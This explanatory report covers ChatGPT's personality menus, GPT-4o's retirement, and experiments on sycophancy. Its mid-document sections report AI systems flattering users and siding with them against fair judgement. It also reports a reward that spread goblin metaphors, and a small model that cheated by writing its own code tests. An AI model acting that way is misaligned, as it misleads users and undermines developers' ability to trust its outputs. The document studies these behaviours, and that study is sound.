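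The next day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that subscribers to the Plus plan could keep using GPT-4o. In the post, which Willison reproduced, he said OpenAI would "watch usage" while considering how long to offer older models. By 12 August the model was back in the menu for all paying users, and Altman promised plenty of notice if OpenAI removed it again, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. People on the free plan could not select GPT-4o.

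TechRadar's *GPT-4o and older LLMs restored for paid ChatGPT users* reported that GPT-5's colder tone had alienated many users. On 15 August, OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer by default, adding small acknowledgements such as "Good question" and "Great start". It said its internal evaluations found no increase in sycophancy, which it defined as "excessive flattery that can feel insincere". This definition is a little too narrow because it leaves out flattery that feels sincere, which is more likely to mislead.

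On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It acknowledged that some Plus and Pro subscribers had wanted the model back for its "conversational style and warmth" and for creative work. It said their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered more control over tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models*, users objected under the hashtag #keep4o and raised concerns about accessibility.

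The 0.1% figure understates demand if it counts all ChatGPT users, because OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for those who paid. Even 0.1% is 100,000 people for every hundred million users. OpenAI gave GPT-4o's users only 15 days' notice, whereas it later gave 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep GPT-4o inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April. Programmers could still use it through OpenAI's API, the interface for building applications on its models.

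OpenAI also changed the models that replaced GPT-4o. It made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational on 22 January and "more measured and grounded in tone" on 10 February, three days before it withdrew GPT-4o. On 11 March it withdrew GPT-5.1, one of the models that GPT-4o's admirers had helped to shape, after four months. ChatGPT users could choose among the styles available at a given time, but they could not keep one once OpenAI changed or withdrew it.

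### Whether people should get the model they choose

One side of this dispute holds that respecting users means giving them what they choose. OpenAI used similar language when it retired GPT-4o, saying that it wanted a version of ChatGPT for over-18s that treated "adults like adults". The argument supports keeping GPT-4o more strongly than it supports the April update. Users can give a thumbs-up in a second without comparing the response with an alternative, but anyone who selected GPT-4o after August had GPT-5 in the same menu and could compare the two for months. These users were also asking for the version that OpenAI had restored in April, without the update that caused the scandal.

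The other side replies that approval in the moment is poor evidence of what people endorse, and that longer use doesn't necessarily make the evidence better. Someone may return to GPT-4o every day because it agrees with them, without learning how often it agrees with everyone else. But a critic could make this argument against almost any preference, so overriding a particular one requires evidence that the assistant distorts people's judgement and that they would object if they knew.

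When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it cited low usage, improvements to its newer models and a wish to focus on the models most people use. These are ordinary commercial reasons, and maintaining old models presumably costs money. But they mean that GPT-4o's remaining users lost the conversational style they preferred because there were few of them. OpenAI did not argue that their preference was mistaken, and did not have to.

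### Experiments on what sycophancy does to users

The best-known evidence of harm comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum, readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. In an example that The Decoder reports, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top reply on Reddit explained that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

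The version of GPT-4o in this research dated from November 2024, before the April update, so OpenAI's rollback did not necessarily restore a model free of sycophancy.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply that either affirmed their conduct or agreed with the Reddit readers that they were wrong. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds of chat. All participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they felt and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the situation. The table shows the effect of the sycophantic version compared with the non-sycophantic one.

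| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply credited to a human or an AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Participant's own conflict, in a live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants liked the version that had these effects. In the 2025 preprint of the same title, which covers the first and third experiments, they rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use the model again. Participants described both models as "objective" and "fair" about equally often, so many presumably did not notice the sycophancy.

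The live experiment had no neutral version, however. Cheng and colleagues instructed one model to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The difference of 1.03 points therefore combines the effects of flattery and condemnation. So does the difference in approval, since people might return to a flattering assistant mainly because the alternative scolded them.

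*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) suggests that dislike of the alternative matters a good deal. It compared an objective persona with an ordinary baseline and two personas with different degrees of sycophancy. On five-point scales, participants rated the objective persona below the baseline by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. The baseline did not differ significantly from either sycophantic persona on these measures. The baseline may already have been as agreeable as users wanted, and may itself have been somewhat sycophantic. Either way, a developer that removes sycophancy carelessly can expect worse ratings.

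Another experiment, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), did include a neutral condition. People who used a sycophantic AI reported slightly lower satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than people who used a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of seven, d = 0.20). They also felt nearly as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. People who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic AI came away thinking worse of the others involved, which may explain the difference in satisfaction.

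In the same research, 500 people talked briefly to unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging systems, then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. The 54.6% who chose the sycophantic system tended to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging system more often said that it gave the most objective advice. A developer that made the sycophantic system everyone's default would go against the choice of the other 45%.

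In the first experiment by Cheng and colleagues, how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends depended on whether the reply endorsed their conduct. Warm, informal wording had no significant effect on either. This suggests that a developer could give GPT-4o's admirers much of the warmth they missed without the harmful agreement, although an experiment with one reply to an imagined dispute is weak evidence about months of conversation. OpenAI described warmth without sycophancy as an unsolved research problem.

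These experiments do not show whether people would endorse their preference for a sycophantic assistant, because they measure what people prefer and intend after using one but do not let them choose again once they know how it behaves. Cheng and colleagues think that preferences may shift when sycophancy becomes visible, much as people lose trust in a friend when they learn that the friend's praise was insincere. A direct test would show users the assistant endorsing both sides of the same quarrel, then offer them the flattering and the frank versions for several weeks each. If they still chose the flattering one, it would be much harder to argue that the developer knew better.

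## What ChatGPT's personality and style settings let a user change

After the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI promised to offer several default personalities. ChatGPT now has seven, along with four adjustments for tone and layout and a box for custom instructions. These settings let a user change the style of its answers considerably, but OpenAI still decides what the options are, how strongly the model responds to them and what its default style is.

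### Seven personalities and four characteristics

As of September 2026, OpenAI's help page lists Default and six other personalities and gives sample answers from each to the same requests. The table summarises their answers to a request for quick advice before a big presentation.

| Personality | OpenAI's description | Advice in the sample answer |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Clear and neutral | Take a slow breath, make eye contact, pause before speaking |
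| Professional | Polished and precise | Breathe in for four seconds and out for six, three times |
| Friendly | Warm and chatty | Take two slow breaths and make eye contact with someone friendly |
| Candid | Direct and encouraging | Think about helping the audience, take a breath, open with the main point |
| Quirky | Playful and imaginative | Exhale, drop your shoulders, remember that you are there to inform people |
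| Efficient | Concise and plain | Pick one core message and repeat it in the opening, body and closing |
| Cynical | Sarcastic and dry | Slow down, breathe, don't cram everything in, check your zipper |

Six of the seven answers recommend some form of breathing, and only Efficient gives a different kind of advice. Like the blunt and warm answers to the panicking speakers, all seven give advice immediately, without a question about the presentation's topic. OpenAI chose these samples as illustrations, and some are only the opening of an answer, so they are weak evidence of how ChatGPT generally behaves. But they fit the idea that a personality changes an answer's wording more than its content.

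Default has a distinct style in the samples, although OpenAI calls it "neutral". One sample describes leafcutter ants as "tiny mushroom farmers", and another uses a rocket emoji in reply to a request for a text adventure. Seven of the nine Default samples contain an em dash, which many readers now associate with ChatGPT, while none of the Efficient samples does. The label "neutral" makes it easy to overlook that a user who never opens the menu gets a style as particular as the other six.

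Below the personalities, users can adjust four characteristics, which are warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji. OpenAI introduced them on 19 December 2025, with the options "More", "Less" and "Default", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI now lets users customize how enthusiastic ChatGPT is*. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* gives the example of a request for job interview tips, where the answer begins "You've got this" with more warmth but goes straight to company research and practised responses with less. Lowering warmth or enthusiasm is not supposed to make the answer shorter or less complete.

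The control for headers and lists is well chosen, because the raters in Community Alignment were sharply divided over them. Length has no control of its own, although it seemed to matter more to Arena's voters than formatting or tone. Someone who wants short answers can pick Efficient, but this also makes the tone plain. To get short, affectionate answers, they would have to ask for them in words or combine Efficient with more warmth, and the two settings might interfere with each other.

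OpenAI has changed the list of personality presets several times. Arora (2025) reported in *ChatGPT Now Lets Indian Users Pick From Eight Personality Presets* that OpenAI added Professional, Candid and Quirky to the existing five with GPT-5.1. OpenAI also renamed Listener as Friendly and Robot as Efficient, and adjusted Default. It has since retired Nerdy. The broadcaster Komando (2026) found in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader* that the remaining seven were still in place on 20 October 2026.

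### What the settings do not affect

OpenAI says that a personality does not change ChatGPT's abilities or the safety rules it follows. When a user asks for an email, a résumé, a social media post or code, ChatGPT is supposed to match the instructions and context instead of the personality. Choosing a personality will therefore make little difference to someone who uses ChatGPT mainly to draft emails. They have to describe the tone they want in the request or in their custom instructions.

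Changing a model's style may also change its ability. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind ChatGPT's free version, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors on all six of OpenAI's measures than the version released three weeks earlier. Answers to OpenAI's health questions became about 12% shorter, and the score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. On a harder set, it fell from 27.2 to 22.8.

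The score of 48.2 was already adjusted for length, so brevity alone probably doesn't explain the drop. But OpenAI changed the model itself, whereas a user who selects Efficient changes only the model's input. The update may also have altered other things. The results are therefore a reason to test each personality for accuracy, but they don't show that Efficient makes more mistakes.

OpenAI says that a saved memory asking for serious, professional responses may override or weaken a playful personality, and that instructions during a conversation can do the same. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls*, the characteristics probably work as an extension of custom instructions. If so, the model has to reconcile several pieces of guidance that may conflict, some of which the user may not remember giving.

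Komando gives the example of an old custom instruction to be supportive, which can override a later choice of Candid. The settings screen would still show Candid because that is what the user selected, so the user could only find out which style is in effect by reading the answers.

### How much a menu can express

Seven personalities and three positions for each of four characteristics make 7 × 3⁴ = 567 combinations. If users were spread evenly across them, one user's settings would convey log₂ 567, or about 9.1 bits of information. A bit is what one learns from a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so the whole menu can reveal about as much as nine such questions. (With Nerdy, there were 648 combinations, or 9.3 bits.)

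Users are not spread evenly across the combinations of settings, which lowers the average information each user's settings provide. Suppose 90% of users keep every default and the other 10% are spread evenly over the remaining 566 combinations. Knowing whether a user has changed anything then provides 0.47 bits on average, and knowing what they chose adds 0.1 × log₂ 566, or 0.91 bits, for a total of about 1.4. The 90% is an invented figure, but any strong tendency to keep the defaults has a similar effect. OpenAI would then learn almost nothing about most users' tastes from their settings.

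Free text can hold far more information than the menu. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, users on the Free and Go plans can save up to 1,500 characters, and those on other plans up to 5,000. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that English carries very roughly one bit per letter. At that rate, even the shorter allowance holds about 1,500 bits, more than 160 times as much as the menu.

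A user can write one sentence to express a preference that none of the 567 combinations covers. The panicking speakers could have written, "Before you give me advice, ask what I have already tried." A user can also make an instruction conditional, for example by asking for paragraphs when discussing a novel and lists when following a recipe, whereas the headers-and-lists control applies the same setting to both.

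These figures measure what the user can ask for, but the model may not do all of it. OpenAI uses information from custom instructions in training, to teach its models to adapt to them "without overdoing it". What counts as overdoing it is a matter of taste, and a user who asks for dry humour may get less of it than they wanted. So OpenAI influences how strongly an instruction affects the answers, even when the user writes it.

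### The rules behind the menu

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should resolve conflicts between instructions. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" in which OpenAI's instructions come first, followed by those of businesses that build on its models and then those of users. A bank could therefore require its assistant to stay formal even if a customer asked for jokes. ChatGPT usually involves no such business, so its users are subject only to OpenAI's rules.

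*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a review of an earlier version of the spec, describes how to settle conflicts between instructions of equal rank. Explicit instructions take priority over implicit ones, and later instructions over earlier ones. So a user who normally wants detailed answers can type "just the date, please" and expect only the date.

Users can override most of the Model Spec, but OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes between defaults according to how easily they should give way:

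- **Hard rules**, such as those against contributing to catastrophic harm, hold whatever the user or the deploying business asks.
- **Truthfulness and objectivity** are defaults that only an explicit instruction can override.
- **Tone and style** are defaults that can also change in response to implicit cues, such as a user who writes in slang.

OpenAI treats truthfulness differently because it holds that a model's factual stance should not drift without the user noticing. Under this rule, a user who selects Friendly is asking ChatGPT to be warm, not to agree with them. Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that this is the right boundary, since the harm they found came from agreement rather than warmth.

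The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants ChatGPT to behave, and ChatGPT may fall short of it. OpenAI says that the document usually describes its goals for up to three months ahead, and that training can accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts it. For example, the April 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic.

In October 2026, OpenAI published a new version organised around five values, one of which is human autonomy. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* reports that the new version removed most of the detailed instructions on style and that the model should now adapt its tone to each person's preferences. This could give users more influence, but ChatGPT will still have a default style, and with fewer written rules, users will find it harder to tell whether OpenAI intended it. OpenAI had itself pointed to this problem in March, when it argued that a public target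 helps people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature.

### Adjustable defaults in Claude and Tinfoil

Anthropic takes a broadly similar approach with Claude. Its constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character and conduct it wants from the model. Businesses that deploy Claude can adjust or restrict its default behaviour within Anthropic's limits, and users can adjust it further within the business's limits. Users can, for instance, ask for crude language or harsh feedback. They can also ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal struggles, provided there are no signs of risk.

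OpenAI treats truthfulness as a default that explicit instructions can override, while Anthropic treats honesty as close to an absolute rule for what Claude sincerely asserts. The practical difference may be small, because both companies allow fiction, role play and one-sided persuasive essays, which cover most of the reasons people ask an assistant to say something untrue.

The constitution also protects some of users' interests against the business deploying Claude. Whatever the business instructs, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Anthropic considers a person's reliance on Claude acceptable if they would endorse it on reflection. Unless Claude asks them, its guess about what they would endorse will depend on Anthropic's training.

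The chat service Tinfoil lets users read and replace the system prompt, which OpenAI controls in ChatGPT and which is hidden in many other products. Users can also enter a nickname, a profession, conversational traits and other background, and can switch off the use of these details without deleting them. They cannot replace the model's training, so they may have to write a long system prompt to counteract habits the model already has.

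### Whether the choice is only apparent

There is some truth in three criticisms of ChatGPT's menu: OpenAI writes the options, "more" and "less" are relative to a default that OpenAI can move, and most users never change that default. But even together, these criticisms don't establish that the menu gives only the appearance of choice.

OpenAI writes the options, which limits users' choice but doesn't make it unreal. A more serious problem is that the options bundle traits together. Candid combines frank criticism with encouragement, so someone who wants only the criticism also has to lower the warmth and enthusiasm settings. Komando recommends doing this, with all four characteristics set to "Less". The ability to make these changes counts in the settings' favour, but the bundle still reflects OpenAI's view that frankness should come with support. OpenAI can also withdraw an option, leaving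 the people who selected it to settle for another.

The default can also change, sometimes for only some users. The October 2026 update applied to Free and Go users and to people using ChatGPT without an account. Plus and Pro subscribers kept their main model and would get the new version only after using up their GPT-6 message allowance. A subscriber who uses ChatGPT all day could therefore find it terser in the evening than in the morning without having changed any settings.

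If OpenAI changes ChatGPT's default style, the effect on users who have adjusted their settings depends on whether those settings are fixed or relative to the default. Suppose warmth runs from 0 to 10, the default is 7 and "less" means two points below the default. A user on "less" gets 5. If OpenAI lowers the default to 5, the same user gets 3, which may be colder than they wanted. If "less" instead means a fixed level of 5, nothing changes for them. OpenAI's descriptions include both kinds of setting. "Use slightly more emojis" is relative to the default. The description of fewer emoji is closer to a fixed rule, because it allows them sparingly in chatty replies and not at all in informational ones. A change to the default would therefore affect some settings more than others.

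Neither detailed custom instructions nor the personality menu can protect a user from a larger redesign. OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT's Chat and Work modes in December 2026. Some early users say the merged version has lost the personality they had built up and behaves like a standard assistant, according to TechRadar's *‘Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone’*. When the reporter asked "How are you?" in each of the existing modes, Chat replied with a smiley and a joke about Mondays, while Work said it was doing well and that it was good to hear from him. The complaints come from a small, self-selected group, and selecting "Latest" in the model menu seemed to restore something like the old style.

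The claim that most people never change the settings is widely repeated but has the least direct evidence. Komando writes that most people have never opened them, and Caswell (2026), in *3 hidden ChatGPT settings most people never turn on*, says much the same about custom instructions, but neither gives a figure. OpenAI presumably has one and could publish it.

Research on defaults makes the claim plausible. In a 2003 experiment, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people whether they would be organ donors. 42% agreed when they had to opt in, 82% when donation was the default, and 79% when they had to choose without a default. The last figure suggests that many of those who didn't opt in had no settled objection to donating.

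Style may be different, because users see it every day and have many chances to become annoyed. They may also get used to it, as the discussion of adaptive preferences suggested. In either case, the number of people who keep the default is poor evidence that they prefer it. The newsletter writer haverin observes in *OpenAI's Goblins* that anyone who skips the characteristics accepts OpenAI's default for each one. That is true, but some of these users may like the defaults, while others may never have heard of the alternatives.

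There are good arguments for offering a menu of personalities. Choosing from a list takes a minute, and many people who would struggle to describe the tone they want may recognise it when they see it, which OpenAI's sample answers help them do. In late 2025, OpenAI also showed some users a pop-up inviting them to try a new personality, which reached people who would never have looked in the settings. Users who find the list too narrow can write custom instructions on any plan.

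Some of the limits also protect users. The menu has no option to make ChatGPT accept whatever the user says as true, and the sycophancy experiments give a good reason to leave it out. OpenAI has promised in the Model Spec not to optimise answers for revenue or for time on the site that does not benefit the user. If it keeps the promise, its control over the default is easier to accept. But in a lawsuit filed on 14 October 2026, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, accuses OpenAI of concealing features that make ChatGPT extraordinarily compliant and flattering in order to keep people, including minors, using it. A court has yet to rule on the accusation.

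The critic is therefore mostly wrong about people who use the controls, and closer to right about people who don't know they exist. Both groups would probably benefit most if OpenAI let users keep a version of the default for some months, or told them inside ChatGPT when it changes. OpenAI currently announces some changes in release notes that few users are likely to read.

### Whether ChatGPT does what the user asks

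Users can also describe the style they want in free text, but this only helps if the model follows their instructions. For a long time, the em dash was a popular example of ChatGPT failing to do so. Users asked it to stop using em dashes, and it agreed but soon used them again. In November 2025, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would finally comply if users put the request in their custom instructions, which he called a small win. He did not announce any change to ChatGPT's default use of em dashes.

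ChatGPT has trouble following an instruction to avoid em dashes, probably in part because a ban requires success in every sentence. If the instruction reduces the chance of an em dash to 1% per sentence, a user who asked for none will still see at least one in about 26% of 30-sentence answers (1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26), even though the instruction may have removed nearly all the dashes. The same result would have fully satisfied a request for fewer dashes. This may be one reason why the emoji control offers "less" but not "none".

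More recently, GPT-6.2 followed the instructions in 78.1% of cases in OpenAI's test of especially difficult requests in the Chat tab, compared with 62.5% for GPT-6, according to Exame's *ChatGPT fica melhor em ler fotos e comparar preços com GPT-6.2 Sol* (2026). Most style requests are presumably easier, so an instruction such as "write in paragraphs" should work more often. But OpenAI chose the requests and scored the results, and GPT-6.2 went first to paying plans, not to Free or Go.

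A model can also follow an instruction but change something else as well. Trenton Chang and colleagues studied this in 2025 by asking language models to rewrite texts so that particular attributes, such as reading difficulty, changed by a given amount. The models often altered attributes that they should have left alone. Better prompts and further training helped to varying degrees, but the side effects remained a problem. OpenAI promises that reducing warmth will not have such side effects on an answer's length or completeness. Its sample for Efficient shows how side effects might look, since the user asked for a plainer style and also got different advice about the presentation.

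New features can also change ChatGPT's answers in ways that the existing settings do not clearly cover. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT has been able since October 2026 to combine text with diagrams, calculators and other interactive elements, and to choose the format automatically. The four characteristics predate this feature, and none is labelled as a control for it. A user who has asked for fewer headers and lists might reasonably assume that the request also covers diagrams. They can ask for fewer diagrams in their custom instructions, but first they have to notice that the setting and the feature are separate.

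### Satisfaction with controls that do nothing

A setting can please people even when it doesn't work. Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues tested this in *The Illusion of Control* (2018), using a social media feed with settings that were supposed to determine which posts appeared. The settings worked for some participants and changed the feed at random for others. People were more satisfied with their feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked, so Vaccaro and colleagues described the settings as placebos.

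When the feed didn't match their expectations, participants often blamed themselves, even if the settings were random. Similarly, a ChatGPT user who chooses less enthusiasm and still gets a gushing answer may blame their wording, when the model didn't follow the setting or an old memory outweighed it.

Some of ChatGPT's settings are probably more likely than others to seem to work when they don't. Anyone can count emoji or see whether an answer contains a list, so users would soon complain if either control were broken. Warmth and enthusiasm are matters of judgement, and a user who has just asked for less warmth may read the next answer as cooler because they expect it to be. Similarly, the name of the Candid personality might be enough to make ordinary criticism seem unusually frank.

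Komando suggests running the same request before and after changing the settings. This is a good start, but ChatGPT's answers vary even when the settings stay the same, so a single pair can mislead. A user could instead collect five answers under each setting, ask a friend to shuffle them, and try to sort them into two piles of five by setting. Guessing would sort all ten correctly less than once in 250 attempts. Users who can't sort the answers may still enjoy the setting, but they have no evidence that it does anything for them.

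## How the "Nerdy" personality changed answers for people who had not chosen it

Until March 2026, ChatGPT's menu had an eighth personality, called Nerdy. OpenAI unintentionally rewarded metaphors about goblins and other creatures when it trained its models to adopt this personality. The metaphors spread to answers for people who had never selected Nerdy, and they increased again in GPT-5.5, which never offered it.

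### Where the goblins appeared

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) is the main account of what happened. The company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, when users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch, and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

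The numbers rose further with GPT-5.4. Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'* reports that some users complained that "goblin" was appearing in "almost every conversation". Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists several phrases, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins".

OpenAI then found that Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3%. Dividing each share of mentions by its share of responses gives the relative rates:

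(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

Responses with the Nerdy personality contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as responses without it. Even so, a third of all the mentions were in responses to people who were not using Nerdy.

This concentration does not prove that training caused it. Nerdy's system prompt described the assistant as an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor", and a model might respond to that with programmers' slang. A reply in the discussion thread *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* points out that engineers often speak of "gremlins in the machine". OpenAI argues that a broad internet trend would have spread more evenly across ChatGPT, but the prompt alone could have concentrated it in Nerdy's answers. The evidence that the reward was responsible comes from what OpenAI found in its training data.

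### What the reward favoured

OpenAI used Codex, its coding assistant, to compare answers a model had written to the same tasks during training, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the answers with those words higher, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

OpenAI does not say how many datasets it used or how much the scores differed. The smallest number of datasets that yields 76.2% is 21, with creature words scoring higher in 16 of them. If the words made no difference and the datasets were independent, a result of 16 or more would occur only about 1.3% of the time. Chance is an unlikely explanation, but it becomes more plausible if OpenAI looked at many rewards and reported the one that stood out.

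An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways, so the reward may have favoured playfulness in general. Scoring pairs of answers that differ only in the word "goblin" would show whether the word itself raised the reward. In either case, the model would have learned to mention goblins, because answers that mentioned them scored higher.

People who selected Nerdy had asked for a playful assistant, and OpenAI had tried to build one, but neither had asked for it to mention goblins. Some users were charmed by the goblins, but nobody could have predicted them from the personality's name. OpenAI had unknowingly determined part of what "playful" meant through its choice of reward.

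### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To see whether the habit spread beyond that prompt, it tracked mentions of goblins and gremlins during training with and without the prompt. The mentions increased by nearly the same relative proportion in both cases.

Similar relative growth can mean very different absolute growth. Suppose that goblins initially appear in 78 of every 10,000 answers with the Nerdy prompt and 1 of every 10,000 without it, and that both rates then grow fivefold, to 390 and 5. Someone who reads 20 answers a day would then see goblins mentioned on most days with the prompt, and about once every hundred days without it.

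The formula for tuned models may explain this. In it, training multiplies an answer's odds by a factor that depends on the answer's reward. If the model learns to apply the same factor for every prompt, a rare word becomes more common by the same proportion in each case, and the prompt affects only how common the word was before training.

Training on the model's own answers can then strengthen the habit. OpenAI describes a loop in which training rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word, and the model starts to use that word more often. Developers then use some of its answers as examples for further training, which makes the word more common still. This last step can happen without the Nerdy prompt. When OpenAI searched the examples it had used to train GPT-5.5, it found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified mentions of raccoons,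 trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

GPT-5.5 is the best evidence that the default itself had changed. Nerdy was never available in GPT-5.5, yet the model mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI left Nerdy answers out of the comparison. OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause of the goblin mentions.

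The reward may have amplified an existing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. The linguistics blogger Ace Linguist (2026) searched old chats and concluded that the habit began with GPT-4o, well before GPT-5.1. One person's chat history is slim evidence, but OpenAI concedes that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

### How much other users were affected

OpenAI published no absolute rates, so mentions of goblins could still have been very rare after a rise of 175%. *ChatGPT Goblins*, from the newsletter Learn AI Repeat, breaks down the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 by personality, using figures that appear to come from one of OpenAI's charts. On these figures, mentions rose by 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under Default, and fell under Efficient and Professional.

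If the breakdown is right, the "Nerdy" personality's effects spread much less evenly in use than OpenAI's measurements during training suggest. People who had chosen another lively personality saw a good deal of them, people on the default saw some, and people who had chosen a plain style may have seen none. But the figures are second-hand and need checking against OpenAI's data.

Few independent counts exist. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a LessWrong forum post written before OpenAI's explanation, tested five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. When asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each mentioned goblins in one answer out of ten, and the three later models never did. When asked for a favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times out of ten, GPT-5.4 three times and GPT-5.5 never. The post presents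 these results as evidence against the theory that training on feedback caused the models to mention goblins.

The test was too small to provide strong evidence. If one answer in a hundred contained a goblin, 30 answers would contain none about 74% of the time. The questions also invited talk about fantasy or single words, whereas users were complaining about metaphors in answers on other subjects. The same post cites Arena's traffic as evidence of the trend but gives no counts. One commenter on the post had asked GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humour in his instructions. After he told the model that he liked the goblins, they appeared every other turn. This fits a habit that had become linked to playfulness in general.

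### Experiments with smaller models

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested when a habit stays tied to the prompt a model learned it under. They trained small open models on answers that all mentioned goblins, with the same system prompt before every example, then measured the habit under other prompts. Their prompts included the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt.

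They repeated the exercise with sycophancy, using examples in which the user proposed a correct answer to an arithmetic problem and the assistant praised it. They then measured how often the model confirmed a wrong answer. The table gives averages over three persona prompts.

| Training | Goblins, persona prompt | Goblins, other prompts | Sycophancy, persona prompt | Sycophancy, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
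| Persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% | 67.1% | 46.1% |
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% | 60.5% | 52.3% |
| No system prompt, then persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% | 77.5% | 70.8% |

When the model learned to mention goblins only under a persona prompt, it rarely mentioned them under other prompts. When it had already learned the habit without a system prompt, the same persona training raised the rate of goblin mentions under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. Persona training can therefore affect other answers much more when the model already has the habit by default. OpenAI was training successive models partly on earlier models' answers, so its models may have been closer to the second case.

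Zhao and colleagues taught these habits by example, whereas OpenAI used rewards. They also ran one experiment with rewards, in which a model could cheat by writing its own test for its code. After training under a prompt that described it as an expert programmer, the model cheated on 49.8% of tasks. Under a prompt that forbade cheating, it cheated on 53.6%. So rewards can spread a behaviour to other prompts even if nobody reuses the model's answers as examples.

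The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues published two months before OpenAI's post, may explain this. According to this model, training an assistant on an answer makes it more like a character who would give that answer. They cite language models that expressed a desire to harm people after training on insecure code, and others that said the United States had 38 states after training on archaic names for birds. Applying this to the goblins is an extrapolation, but each rewarded metaphor might have made the assistant slightly more whimsical in every conversation.

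If this explanation is right, naming goblins in the Nerdy prompt during training would have confined more of them to that personality. Models trained on insecure code did not become broadly malicious when the training prompts were explicit requests for such code, presumably because writing it then showed only that the assistant followed instructions. The published parts of the Nerdy prompt call for playful language but do not mention creatures.

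### The remedies

OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March. If its users moved to other personalities and then saw goblins mentioned as often as everyone else did, retiring it would by itself have cut total goblin mentions by about two-thirds. It did not change answers for people who had never used Nerdy, because removing an option from a menu does not change the model. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out data containing creature words.

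These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that the model was told not to talk about goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. The same instructions also told it to match its tone to its personality, according to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*.

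OpenAI also published a command for people who wanted Codex to mention goblins again. It copies Codex's instructions, deletes every line that mentions goblins and starts Codex with the rest. This is an unusually clear case of a developer-set preference that users could read and reverse, if they were comfortable with a command line. OpenAI describes no equivalent for ChatGPT, where users who wanted fewer goblins would have had to ask for that in their custom instructions.

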